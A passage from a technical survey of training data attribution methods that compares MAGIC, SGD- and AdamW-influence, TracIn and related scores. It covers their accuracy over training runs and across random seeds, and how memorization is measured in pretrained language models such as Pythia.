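These figures aren't comparable with most LDS results, because Ilyas and Engstrom kept the random starting point and the batch order fixed. Their retrained models differed only in their data, which removes the noise between runs that limits even a perfect method's score in the usual test. Fixing the randomness also favors MAGIC over methods designed to estimate an average over runs, but it suits questions about one particular model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that the usual LDS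 can't evaluate answers to such questions.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth, and engineers have to modify them before MAGIC can work.

### The optimizer, the learning rate and the length of the run

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, divide the errors of these methods into three kinds:

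| Error | Cause |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The formula assumes a different training procedure from the real one |
| Algorithm | The formula is only a first-order approximation |
| System | Rounding, and processors that don't give identical results every time |

System error was small, and it affects retraining too. The main configuration error came from the optimizer. SGD-influence assumes plain SGD, but most large models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient and uses both to set the size of each step. Leaving out an example changes both averages, which changes later steps. Deng and colleagues' correction, AdamW-influence, tracks changes in the averages as well as the parameters, which roughly triples the memory and compute.

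They trained four models with AdamW, left single examples out of single updates, and compared the change in the final loss with the estimates. The table gives Spearman correlations:

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
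| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The gain comes from matching the formula to the optimizer. When Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence reached 0.707, while AdamW-influence reached only 0.047.

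After the correction, most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation. A larger learning rate increases the error at each step, and a longer run gives the errors more steps to accumulate. With GPT-2, increasing the number of text blocks from 512 to 1,024 lengthened the run from 48 steps to 96. The correlation of AdamW-influence then fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 0.00001. In the MNIST runs, the estimates ranked examples from the last few steps almost perfectly at every learning rate.

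The best figures come from easy conditions. Every run had fewer than 100 steps. AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so in the 78 steps of an MNIST run at 0.00001, a parameter moves by less than about 0.001, which is too little for a network that starts from random weights to learn much. The test also leaves an example out of only one update. For the MNIST and Llama models, which trained for one epoch, this is the same as leaving it out of the dataset, but GPT-2 trained for three epochs and still trained on the example in the other two.

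Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. On MNIST, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error, so it could flag the least reliable scores.

### Learning arithmetic over a full run

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on much longer runs. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, single-operation facts, verbal descriptions and code. The models were trained on problems with multiplication followed by addition, then tested on 200 problems with the order reversed. MAGIC scored every 512-token block of training text for its effect on the loss on the test problems.

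Over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, MAGIC produced no finite score for 44.7% of the blocks, because the gradient it carries backward grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Even 0.4% growth per step multiplies the gradient by about 10⁵³ over the whole run, and single-precision numbers only go up to about 10³⁸. In the SGD formula, a factor of 1 − ηh is greater than 1 wherever the curvature h is negative, so a tiny shift can grow exponentially.

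Clipping the backward gradient whenever it grew too large made every score finite, but the LDS was 0.217 for one random seed and 0.168 for another. Each LDS comes from 12 retrained subsets, and correlations between unrelated lists of 12 would have a standard deviation of about 0.3. The results are consistent with chance or a moderate correlation, but not with the near-perfect agreement that MAGIC achieved elsewhere. Clipped scores are also no longer exact derivatives, so the clipping, as well as the length of the run, may have lowered the LDS.

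Short stretches worked far better. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model, trained each for 100 more steps on new text, and attributed only those steps. They then removed 1% of the blocks at a time and retrained from the same checkpoint, 48 times for each window:

| Test problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
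| 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

Agreement was lowest when the skill was just appearing. For the smaller model with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Agreement was also lower with smaller batches in some windows, but Lee and colleagues usually changed the batch size and the number of steps together, so their separate effects aren't clear.

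A gradient product from one checkpoint had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21 in six windows where MAGIC scored 0.57 to 0.99. Its results looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, but they didn't predict the effects of retraining. A plausible list of influential examples is therefore poor evidence that a method works. Zhang and colleagues found that even untrained networks give informative attributions, presumably because similar examples have similar gradients before any learning. The comparison with MAGIC doesn't cover TracIn with several checkpoints. Lee and colleagues tried to include SOURCE, but it was still processing its first segment when it passed their 24-hour limit.

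MAGIC's scores were accurate only for the run that produced them. Block rankings from different random seeds had correlations of 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Changing the batch size, optimizer or damping while keeping the same blocks gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Even within one window, no single ranking could have worked for every test problem. The problems all had the same form, but their rankings had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.42.

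The differences between formats were more stable. Worked examples and single-operation facts were usually about twice as common in the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the training text overall, and the same was true of the most harmful 5%. Both formats had large effects on the loss, but a block's format didn't determine whether it helped or harmed.

Lee and colleagues then removed one format at a time and trained the model for eight epochs. The model solved none of the 200 problems without worked examples, compared with an average of 148 after removing the same number of random blocks. It solved 126 without single-operation facts, 139 without code and 144 without verbal descriptions. This order matches the formats' shares of the most helpful blocks, though the order of four formats would match by chance one time in 24. Worked examples also share the test's layout, so part of their effect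 may come from teaching it.

### Reinforcement learning

Later steps matter even more in online reinforcement learning, where a model repeatedly acts, records the results and trains on them. Leaving out one record changes the model's later actions, and therefore its later training data. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) propagates both effects through training with factors like those in SGD-influence.

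The first experiment kept the later data fixed and measured the effect of removing a record after one to five rounds of training, each with many gradient steps. TracIn's scores closely matched the measured effect after one round but not after more. RL-IF's agreement declined slowly as rounds were added. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some records looked harmful at first but improved the model in the long run. TracIn can't detect that later benefit from the step that used the record.

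When the later data could change, RL-IF agreed with retraining better than TracIn did over two rounds, but its agreement was still weak. Its LDS was 0.192 on one simulated walking task and 0.218 on another, compared with 0.055 and 0.138 for TracIn. TracIn was still somewhat informative over two rounds in FrozenLake, a simple navigation game, where its Pearson correlation with removal was 0.54, compared with 0.69 for RL-IF and 0.46 for a version of RL-IF that ignores changes in the later data. The standard errors on 0.54 and 0.46 were about 0.16, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

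### When checkpoints can replace a single snapshot

| Method | What it drops | What it needs from training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | Every other checkpoint, and curvature | One checkpoint |
| TracIn | The effect of later steps | A few checkpoints |
| SGD-influence | The optimizer's running averages and higher-order effects | Parameters and batches at every step |
| AdamW-influence | Higher-order effects | The same, plus both running averages |
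| SOURCE | Changes within a segment | A few checkpoints per segment |
| MAGIC | Higher-order effects | Enough saved states to repeat the run exactly |

For a short fine-tuning run, or the last hundred or so steps of a long one, following the actual steps is better than using a single checkpoint, provided the formula matches the optimizer. For a model with 152 million parameters, saving the parameters and AdamW's two averages takes 1.8 gigabytes per step, so 100 steps need a manageable 180 gigabytes or so. Saving all 91,553 steps of Lee and colleagues' main run would have taken about 167 terabytes. MAGIC avoids most of this storage but must replay the training for each query.

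TracIn with a few checkpoints is harder to recommend. It requires more gradients than a single-checkpoint product and still ignores later steps. In an indirect test, Deng and colleagues used different methods to select half of a fine-tuning set for Llama 3.2-1B. Test perplexity (lower is better) was 2.15 with the TracIn selection and 1.96 with the AdamW-influence selection.

Engineers can also record gradients while the model trains, so that later queries need no replay. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) stores a compressed gradient for each example, along with an estimate of the curvature. This added 2.6% to fine-tuning time for a model with a billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. The scores had an LDS of 0.64 on a small transformer, but neither Traceprop nor its competitors gave a usable signal on a pretrained model with 160 million parameters. Unlike MAGIC, Traceprop doesn't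 follow an example's effect through later training steps.

Lee and colleagues' results give no reason to expect any of these methods to rank individual examples reliably over a long pretraining run. Even within a short window, the ranking describes only one run. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging MAGIC over several random seeds to estimate an example's average effect, but that could take many runs. If rankings from two runs correlate at 0.05, the average over 19 runs would correlate at only about 0.7 with the average over unlimited runs, and every query would need 19 replays.

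## Rankings that change with the checkpoint or the training run

Rankings of the same training data can differ between runs with different random seeds. They can also differ between checkpoints of one run, because influence changes as the model learns. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that an example can help with a prediction early in training and harm it later.

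### Influence that changes sign

Their explanation comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that describes learning as a series of stages separated by abrupt moves from one kind of solution to another. To measure influence at a checkpoint, they make many slightly altered copies of the model and record each copy's loss on every example. Training on one example helps another if their losses rise and fall together across the copies, and harms it if one loss tends to rise when the other falls. This measure, the Bayesian influence function, needs no inverse Hessian, so it also works at checkpoints far from a minimum.

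During a move between solutions, some copies have the old solution and some have the new one. This adds a term to the covariance between the losses on examples i and j:

π(1 − π) × (difference in loss on i) × (difference in loss on j),

where π is the fraction of copies with the old solution, and each difference is between the average losses under the two solutions. If the differences are 1 and 2, the term is 0.5 when the copies are evenly split but only 0.18 when nine tenths have the same solution. Influence should therefore peak during transitions. It can also change sign, for example if the new solution improves one prediction and worsens the other. The theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner, and its connection to ordinary training is still the main gap in the argument, as Lee, Smith and colleagues acknowledge.

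The predictions were tested on a small linear network that learns 15 properties of eight plants and animals. The network learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on "dog" at first improves performance on "sparrow", because both are animals. Once the network starts to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" makes performance on "sparrow" worse, and the harm peaks during that transition.

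Retraining without "dog" and comparing the losses throughout training gave a similar pattern. The agreement is partly due to selection, because the plotted Bayesian estimates use the settings that correlated best with retraining. But a formula derived for this type of network gave the same pattern without this tuning.

In another test, they removed "dog" for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a 10,000-epoch run. Removing it hurt "cat" most around epoch 3,000 and helped "cat" most around epoch 6,000, when the network was learning to tell the two apart. The most sensitive period for "sparrow" came earlier. The test measured the change in loss only during the 100 epochs of each removal, so it shows when "dog" mattered but not whether the effect lasted until the end of training.

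### What sums and snapshots miss

The following illustration, which isn't from the paper, uses kernel regression to get exact numbers for a similar case. Suppose a model trains on only "dog" and "sparrow", which have a similarity of 0.5, and predicts four properties of each. Three properties, such as "moves" and "breathes", are 1 for both animals. The fourth is 1 for fur and −1 for feathers.

The errors on the shared properties shrink as e^(−1.5t), because training on either animal helps with both. The error on the fourth shrinks only as e^(−0.5t), because the two animals pull the model in opposite directions. At time t, training on "dog" lowers the loss on "sparrow" at a rate of

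0.5 × (3e^(−3t) − e^(−t)).

Positive numbers in the table mean that "dog" helps:

| Time | Current rate | Sum so far | Loss on "sparrow" without "dog" minus loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.11 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.06 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| 5 | −0.003 | 0.003 | −0.003 |

The rate changes sign at about t = 0.55. Before then, "dog" lowers the loss on "sparrow" by a total of 0.19, and afterwards it raises it by the same amount. A TracIn sum over the whole run is therefore zero, the same as for an example unrelated to sparrows. A snapshot at t = 5 shows a slight harm but not the earlier benefit.

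Zero is correct for the finished model, which eventually fits "sparrow" perfectly with or without "dog". It is misleading only as a description of how the model learned. Lee, Smith and colleagues make a similar point about TracIn and SOURCE, whose sums may accurately reflect an example's total effect but hide its role in particular stages of training.

The terms in TracIn self-influence can't cancel in this way, because each one is a squared gradient norm. The ranking can still depend on which stages of training the sum covers. The same is true for any score that stops before training ends, such as when the weight norm peaks.

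### Stages in language models

Lee, Smith and colleagues also applied the Bayesian influence function to checkpoints of a 14-million-parameter model from the public Pythia series. Very early in training, learning either opening or closing brackets helped the model predict the other, but this effect soon reversed as the model learned to distinguish them.

They looked most closely at induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" has appeared in a text and "A" appears again, the model should predict "B". The influence of such tokens on one another began to grow after about 128 training steps, peaked at around 30,000 and then fell, so an influence function computed only at the end of training would miss the peak.

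They tested whether timing has a causal effect by training a 3-million-parameter model several times from the same starting point and with the same data order. In each run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a different 500-step window. Without this extra weight, the attention heads responsible for induction formed at around step 7,000. Adding it in the earliest windows delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. It made little difference at steps 2,000–2,500, but at steps 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500 it made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000.

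Giving the same tokens the same extra weight therefore had opposite effects at different times. All the runs used the same starting point and data order, so the experiment doesn't show how much the useful window moves between seeds.

### Disagreement between seeds and architectures

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, measured how well scores for individual images reproduce when only the seed changes. They fine-tuned two pretrained classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the attention-based DeiT-Small, on about 1,400 retinal scans and 5,094 photographs of birds. After each epoch, they recorded whether the model classified each training image correctly, and they fitted a forgetting rate to each image's record. The table gives average Spearman correlations between pairs of runs, from ten runs of each setup on the same training images:

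| Score | Scans, ResNet-18 | Scans, DeiT-Small | Birds, ResNet-18 | Birds, DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted forgetting rate | 0.446 | 0.588 | 0.444 | 0.366 |
| Number of forgetting events | 0.385 | 0.561 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| First epoch learned | 0.412 | 0.716 | 0.519 | 0.562 |

These figures are far below the 0.892 that Toneva and colleagues found for forgetting counts when training on CIFAR-10 from scratch, though the comparison is rough because theirs is a Pearson correlation. Fine-tuning probably causes too little forgetting to measure well. Between 55% and 77% of the images were never forgotten once learned, and most of the others were forgotten and then relearned.

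The fitted rate assumes that the model learns an image and then permanently forgets it, which happened to at most 0.8% of images. In practice, the rate mostly separates images the model forgot at least once from those it never forgot.

The forgetting rate is so noisy that a much earlier measurement predicts it about as well as the forgetting rate from another run does. Forgetting rates from runs with different training splits correlated at 0.35 to 0.53. The loss after only five epochs, with all but the last layer frozen, correlated at 0.29 to 0.43 with another run's forgetting rate and was the better predictor in two of the four setups.

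An earlier version of the study reported almost no agreement between seeds. Daga and Ramu had matched images by their position in the training set, but changing the seed also changed which images were in the set and their order, so the same position usually held different images in different runs. Matching by filename raised the correlations from 0.002–0.137 to 0.35–0.53. They recommend checking that the code gives a correlation of exactly 1 when it compares a run with itself.

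Runs with different architectures agreed less than runs with the same one. The correlation between ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small was 0.30 on the scans and 0.19 on the birds. The gap remained when Daga and Ramu cut every run to the same number of epochs, so training length didn't explain it. On the birds, the two architectures also used different batch sizes, which may account for some of the gap.

Averaging over a few runs doesn't make every rank stable, even when the models are trained from scratch. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 40 times and computed eight scores, including average loss, forgetting counts, EL2N and VoG. The median change in an image's rank from one five-run average to another was 3–10% of the dataset, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among 50,000 images. Between 5% and 20%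 of the images moved from one side of the median score to the other. Difficult images generally varied most, and they are usually the ones of interest.

Kwok and colleagues also compared ResNets and VGG networks of different widths and depths. For most scoring methods, the scores of eight architecture-sensitive images were enough to tell VGG-16 from ResNet-20 without error. Other images had nearly the same score in every architecture, so a ranking from one network is partly valid for another. The images whose rankings transfer least are mainly difficult ones.

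### How noise limits agreement

Noise between runs limits how well any two scores can agree. Suppose each score is the sum of a stable part, which is the same in every run, and independent noise. The reliability of the score is the fraction of its variance that comes from the stable part, which equals the expected correlation between two runs. Noise adds to the variance of each score but not to their covariance, so

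observed correlation = correlation of the stable parts × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

The correlation between the stable parts of two scores can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a training-dynamics score has a reliability of 0.5 and the reference score has a reliability of 0.9, the ceiling is √0.45, or about 0.67. An observed correlation of 0.60 would imply a correlation of about 0.89 between the stable parts. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for Spearman correlations.

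Much of the apparent disagreement between architectures is noise, but a substantial difference remains. On the retinal scans, the forgetting rates have reliabilities of 0.446 and 0.588, which limits the expected correlation between architectures to 0.51 even if the stable parts of the rates agree perfectly. The observed correlation of 0.30 therefore implies that the stable parts correlate at about 0.59. The same calculation gives 0.48 for the birds.

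In Ravikumar and colleagues' comparison, forgetting counts on CIFAR-100 had a correlation of 0.59 with memorization scores. Noise is a less convincing explanation for this low correlation. If the counts are about as reliable on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, noise in them would still allow a correlation of up to about 0.94, so most of the disagreement must come from the counts measuring something different.

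When the reference is a single run's ranking, even a perfect estimate of the average effects can have a very low correlation with it. With a reliability of 0.05, which is within the range for the arithmetic study, that correlation would be only 0.22.

The ceiling assumes that the two scores have independent noise, which may not be true if they come from the same run. Kwok and colleagues found that closely related scores, such as average loss and average accuracy, vary together from run to run. Comparing them within one run therefore overstates how well their stable parts agree.

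They also found that every pair of scores had a correlation above 0.6 after averaging over runs, and that a single common dimension explained about 85% of the variation. A new score's correlation with the memorization score must therefore be well above 0.6 before we can conclude that it measures memorization better than an ordinary difficulty score does.

### What averaging over runs buys

Averaging over k runs raises reliability from ρ to

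kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For the forgetting counts of Toneva and colleagues, ρ = 0.892 and k = 5 give 0.976, exactly the correlation they found between two groups of five runs. The table shows the highest correlation that a score could have with a noise-free reference:

| Reliability of one run | One run | Five runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
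| 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Five runs remove most of the noise from even the least reliable score, and the next five remove much less. Someone who is training a model anyway gets the first run's scores without an extra run, but averaging over ten runs requires nine more. Ten runs are still only 1/400 of the 4,000 models that Feldman and Zhang trained for CIFAR-100, but even ten are unrealistic for a model so large that its developers can train it only once.

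Averaging also can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. CSL averaged over a thousand runs would still rank the conflicting "crab" and "spider" images above many images that are more strongly memorized.

Grouping examples also reduces noise and needs no extra runs. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) attributes the behavior of models for tabular data to the synthetic tasks used in pretraining. When tasks were ranked individually, the stability of the rankings across seeds and checkpoints was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. Grouping tasks from the same generating process raised these figures to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84. The gain is modest, and the grouped rankings no longer distinguish tasks within a group.

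*From Behavior to Provenance* also warns that two methods can each be reproducible and still disagree about which tasks matter. Reproducibility alone is not evidence that a score measures influence, since sorting examples by filename also gives the same ranking every time.

### Influence as a change in a distribution

The usual leave-one-out effect compares average outputs, so it can miss changes in how much the outputs vary between training runs. Suppose a model trained with an example gives some prediction a probability of 0.5 in every training run. Without the example, half the runs give it 0.2 and half give it 0.8. The average effect is zero, even though removing the example has made the probability vary widely between runs.

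*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines influence as the difference between two distributions of outputs, one from models trained with the example and one from models trained without it. The difference can be in the mean, the variance, or the whole distribution. For the whole distribution, the paper uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. In the case above, the distance is 0.3.

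In a small regression problem, the training point with the largest effect on the average prediction was not the one with the largest Wasserstein distance. Removing the second point barely moved the average prediction but made the models disagree much more. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find images whose removal should reduce the variance between runs, and retraining without those images did reduce it.

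For memorization scores, the mean is enough because each prediction is either right or wrong, so the probability of a right answer determines the whole distribution. For losses and probabilities, the difference between the mean and the distribution matters because many different distributions can have the same mean, and the LDS measures only effects on the mean.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that low correlations between influence functions and single leave-one-out runs often come from noise in retraining. Suppose removing an example changes the average loss by 0.01, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 200 runs that include the example and 200 that leave it out, the standard error of the difference is 0.01, as large as the effect. Reducing it to a third of the effect takes 1,800 runs of each kind.

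A theorem in the paper supports this. If training converges to a local minimum with a suitably shrinking learning rate, and several other conditions hold, tracing an example's effect through the training steps gives the same result as an influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat. On a regression task, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 0.9 late in training. One could then estimate the distribution of models trained without a given example by training several models on all the data and shifting each one by its influence function. This avoids retraining for every example but still takes several training runs.

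### f-INE and rare but large effects

When effects vary between runs, there may be no single correct ranking. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two harmful training points. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Someone who will retrain once and wants a dependable gain should remove the first, but someone who will train 20 models and keep the best should remove the second, because there is an 88% chance that at least one model will gain the full point.

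Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily a statistical test could tell, from a model's output, whether an example was in the training set. Fully describing this takes a curve that shows how often the test misses a removal at each false-alarm rate. They prove that when training consists of many similar steps, this curve approaches the one for distinguishing two normal distributions whose means are μ standard deviations apart. μ alone then ranks all the examples. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test would detect a removal 26% of the time if μ were 1 and 91% of the time if μ were 3.

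Measuring μ directly would require retraining hundreds of models, so their algorithm, f-INE, uses gradients from training instead. At many checkpoints, it compares the test example's gradient with the gradients of a random batch that includes the training example and another batch that leaves it out. This produces two sets of similarities, and μ measures how distinguishable they are. Panda and colleagues say this needs a single training run, although the algorithm also trains an auxiliary model to subtract trends common to both sets of similarities.

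The shortcut changes what μ measures. Both sets of similarities come from a model trained on the example, so f-INE never uses a model trained without it. The spread of each set comes from different checkpoints and batches within one run, so it may differ from the spread between runs.

The consistency of f-INE was compared with that of LESS, a version of TracIn for language models, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds. Relative to its average size, each example's score varied 64% less between seeds with f-INE than with LESS. But this measure exaggerates variation in scores close to zero, because it divides by a tiny average. LESS averages similarities that may be positive or negative, while f-INE keeps the most extreme value of μ over many thresholds, so part of f-INE's advantage could come from how the scores are scaled. The experiment also didn't test whether the more consistent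 scores better predict the effects of retraining.

### One model or the training procedure

Whether variation between seeds is noise depends on the question. Someone investigating why a deployed model gave a wrong answer wants an explanation specific to that model. If another seed would have produced the same answer for different reasons, averaging over seeds would obscure that explanation. Methods that follow one run exactly, such as MAGIC, suit this kind of question, and the reliability ceiling doesn't apply here.

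Someone choosing which examples to keep for future training needs to know how each example affects the training procedure's results across runs, because the next model will have a different seed. The natural measure is the average effect over runs, or the whole distribution of effects if rare failures would be serious.

A training-dynamics score from one run describes that run and is only indirect evidence of what the training procedure usually does. Comparisons with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores, which are averages over thousands of models, test how well such a score reflects the procedure's usual behavior, but not how well CSL, for example, identifies what one particular model has memorized. Testing that would require repeating the model's own run with the same initial weights and batch order, leaving out one example at a time.

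## Pretraining and fine-tuning of language models

Retraining a large language model with one text left out costs too much, but most training-dynamics scores need the model to see each example many times. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers often go through the data only once. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller dataset, usually makes at most a few passes through the data.

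### What a single pass leaves to measure

If the model trains on each text only once, a text's cumulative loss has a single term, its forgetting count is always zero and its learning time is undefined. The single loss is logged just before the model trains on the text. Unlike the usual scores, it therefore measures how well the model predicts a text it hasn't trained on. The losses also aren't comparable between texts, because texts that come later in training tend to have lower losses and there are no further epochs to even this out.

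The loss on a text is an average over its tokens, so it can hide a large change on a few important ones. Suppose a text of 2,048 tokens contains a 20-token postal address. If the model memorizes the address, the loss on each of those tokens might fall from 5 to 0.1, but the average over the text falls by only 0.05. Ordinary differences in average loss between texts, such as a legal notice and a poem, are many times larger.

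Running saved checkpoints over the training data recovers the history of each text's loss, but it takes a lot of compute. Each Pythia model trained for 143,000 steps on 1,024 texts at a time, or about 146 million texts, and has 154 public checkpoints. Computing every text's loss at every checkpoint would take 22.5 billion forward passes. Training took the equivalent of about three forward passes per text, or 440 million in total. The full history would therefore need about 51 times as much compute as training did, so researchers work with samples.

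### Three meanings of memorization

| Meaning | Test |
|---|---|
| Verbatim reproduction | Given the start of a training text, the model continues it word for word |
| Counterfactual memorization | The model predicts the text better than it would have without training on it |
| Vulnerability to attack | An outsider can tell from the model's outputs whether the text was in the training set |

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that treating verbatim reproduction as memorization assumes the model couldn't have completed the text without training on it. This assumption is reasonable for a long, complicated passage but less so for short or formulaic text, which a model may complete correctly just because it is easy to predict.

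Depending on the definition of memorization, a high loss can indicate either more or less of it. Images with a high loss during training tend to have high memorization scores, but texts that a model reproduces verbatim tend to have a low loss, because the model has to predict every token correctly. Someone who applies a score from image classifiers to verbatim reproduction may therefore have to reverse the ranking.

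### Counterfactual memorization of groups of texts

Lesci and colleagues estimate counterfactual memorization from the checkpoints of a single run. They take a group of texts that the model trained on between two checkpoints, and a set of held-out texts that it never trained on. They then use difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics:

memorization = (improvement on the trained texts) − (improvement on the held-out texts).

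Both improvements run from the last checkpoint before the model trained on the group to some later checkpoint. With made-up average losses, the calculation looks like this:

| | Loss before | Loss after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained texts | 2.50 | 2.30 | 0.20 |
| Held-out texts | 2.60 | 2.45 | 0.15 |

The estimate is 0.05. Comparing only the later losses would give 0.15, because the trained texts were already easier by 0.10. Subtracting the earlier losses also reduces noise. If a text's losses before and after training have a correlation of 0.95, the estimate has a tenth of the variance of the simpler comparison.

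The method assumes that the trained texts would have improved as much as the held-out ones if the model hadn't trained on them. This can be true on average without being true of any particular text. Suppose two texts both improve by 0.20, but one would have improved by 0.20 anyway and the other by only 0.10. Their true memorization is 0 and 0.10. If the held-out texts improve by 0.15 on average, the method estimates 0.05 for both, which is the correct average but wrong for each text. The method therefore can't rank individual texts.

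For Pythia, Lesci and colleagues grouped training texts by stretches of 1,000 steps and sampled 100 from each group. Including held-out texts, they evaluated 16,300 texts at 96 checkpoints. This took 1.6 million forward passes, about 0.4% of the training compute. Memorization measured right after training on a group was stronger early in the run and roughly followed the learning rate. It then faded and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models retained more, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, retained nothing detectable. By the end of the first epoch, many groups showed no significant memorization, and the most recent groups showed the most. The pattern for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, could be predicted from the pattern for the 410-million-parameter model.

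A group without significant memorization may still contain a text that the model can recite. If one text in 100 improves by 2.0 and the rest don't change, the group's average improves by only 0.02. Lesci and colleagues also didn't compare their estimates with retraining. This would be feasible for a small model, because training it once more without a whole group would test the estimated average for that group, apart from the noise between runs.

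### Early signs of verbatim memorization

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) say in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that predicting which sequences a pretraining run will memorize is still an open problem. Repetition and recency don't fully explain it. The paper cites evidence that models absorb new text most readily about 10–20% of the way into training, even though they have more unused capacity before that.

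In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of memorization in the Pythia models. They counted a sequence as memorized if the final model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They compared 32 memorized sequences that had more than five copies in the training data, 32 memorized sequences that had at most five, and two control groups of 32 sequences with similar numbers of copies. In the one-billion-parameter model, the losses of the frequent memorized sequences separated from those of the controls after 256 steps, and the losses of the rare ones did so after 1,000 steps, both within the first 1% of training.

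For the rare sequences, training on them can't be the main cause of this separation. After 1,000 of 143,000 steps, a sequence with five copies has only about a 3.5% chance of having appeared even once. Their losses were probably lower because the text was easier to predict, which made it easier to memorize later. An early loss can therefore predict verbatim memorization even when it doesn't reflect any memorization so far.

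Eichin and colleagues also simulated a training step on each sequence and measured how closely the update aligned with the direction that lowers the sequence's own loss. For most of training, the cosine similarity was 0.3–0.4 for the frequent memorized sequences, about 0.25 for the rare ones and 0.18 for the controls. Updates from other data tended to undo what the model had learned about the frequent sequences, but not the rare ones. This may explain why some sequences need many repetitions to be memorized. Combining such measurements with the loss predicted memorization better than the loss alone, especially early in training and in larger models. The test used only 128 sequences, half of them memorized, so it was far easier than finding a few memorized texts among millions.

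The memorization labels were also uncertain. When Eichin and colleagues repeated an earlier study's test, 10% to 20% of the sequences that study had listed as memorized failed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. One wrong token out of 32 is enough to change the result.

### Progress towards the final parameters

Measuring a training text's influence normally requires choosing a prediction to explain, and in pretraining there is no obvious one to choose. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measure influence relative to the final parameters θ* instead. A text scores highly if training on it moves the model closer to θ*.

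When a training step moves the parameters from θ to θ + Δ, the squared distance to θ* falls by

2Δ·(θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖².

If Δ_k is the part of the movement that comes from text k, that text's share is

2Δ_k·(θ* − θ) − Δ_k·Δ.

For example, a model might have a single parameter that is now 0 and will be 1 at the end of training. If the two texts in a batch move it by 0.3 and −0.1, the parameter goes to 0.2, and its squared distance from its final value falls from 1 to 0.64. The texts score 0.54 and −0.18, which add up to the drop of 0.36.

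The exact score requires the parameters at every step. Nishida and colleagues approximate it from the saved checkpoints before and after the step, θ_c and θ_c′:

2Δ_k·(θ* − θ_c) − Δ_k·(θ_c′ − θ_c), with Δ_k = −η∇L(text k, θ_c).

The two terms combine into 2Δ_k·(θ* − m), where m is the midpoint between the checkpoints. The score therefore measures whether a gradient step on the text points in the direction from m to θ*, the parameters at the end of training. It treats every text in the interval, which is usually 1,000 steps long, as if the model had been trained on it at θ_c. It also assumes plain SGD, although Pythia was trained with an adaptive optimizer. The same kind of mismatch made SGD-influence less accurate on GPT-2 and Llama.

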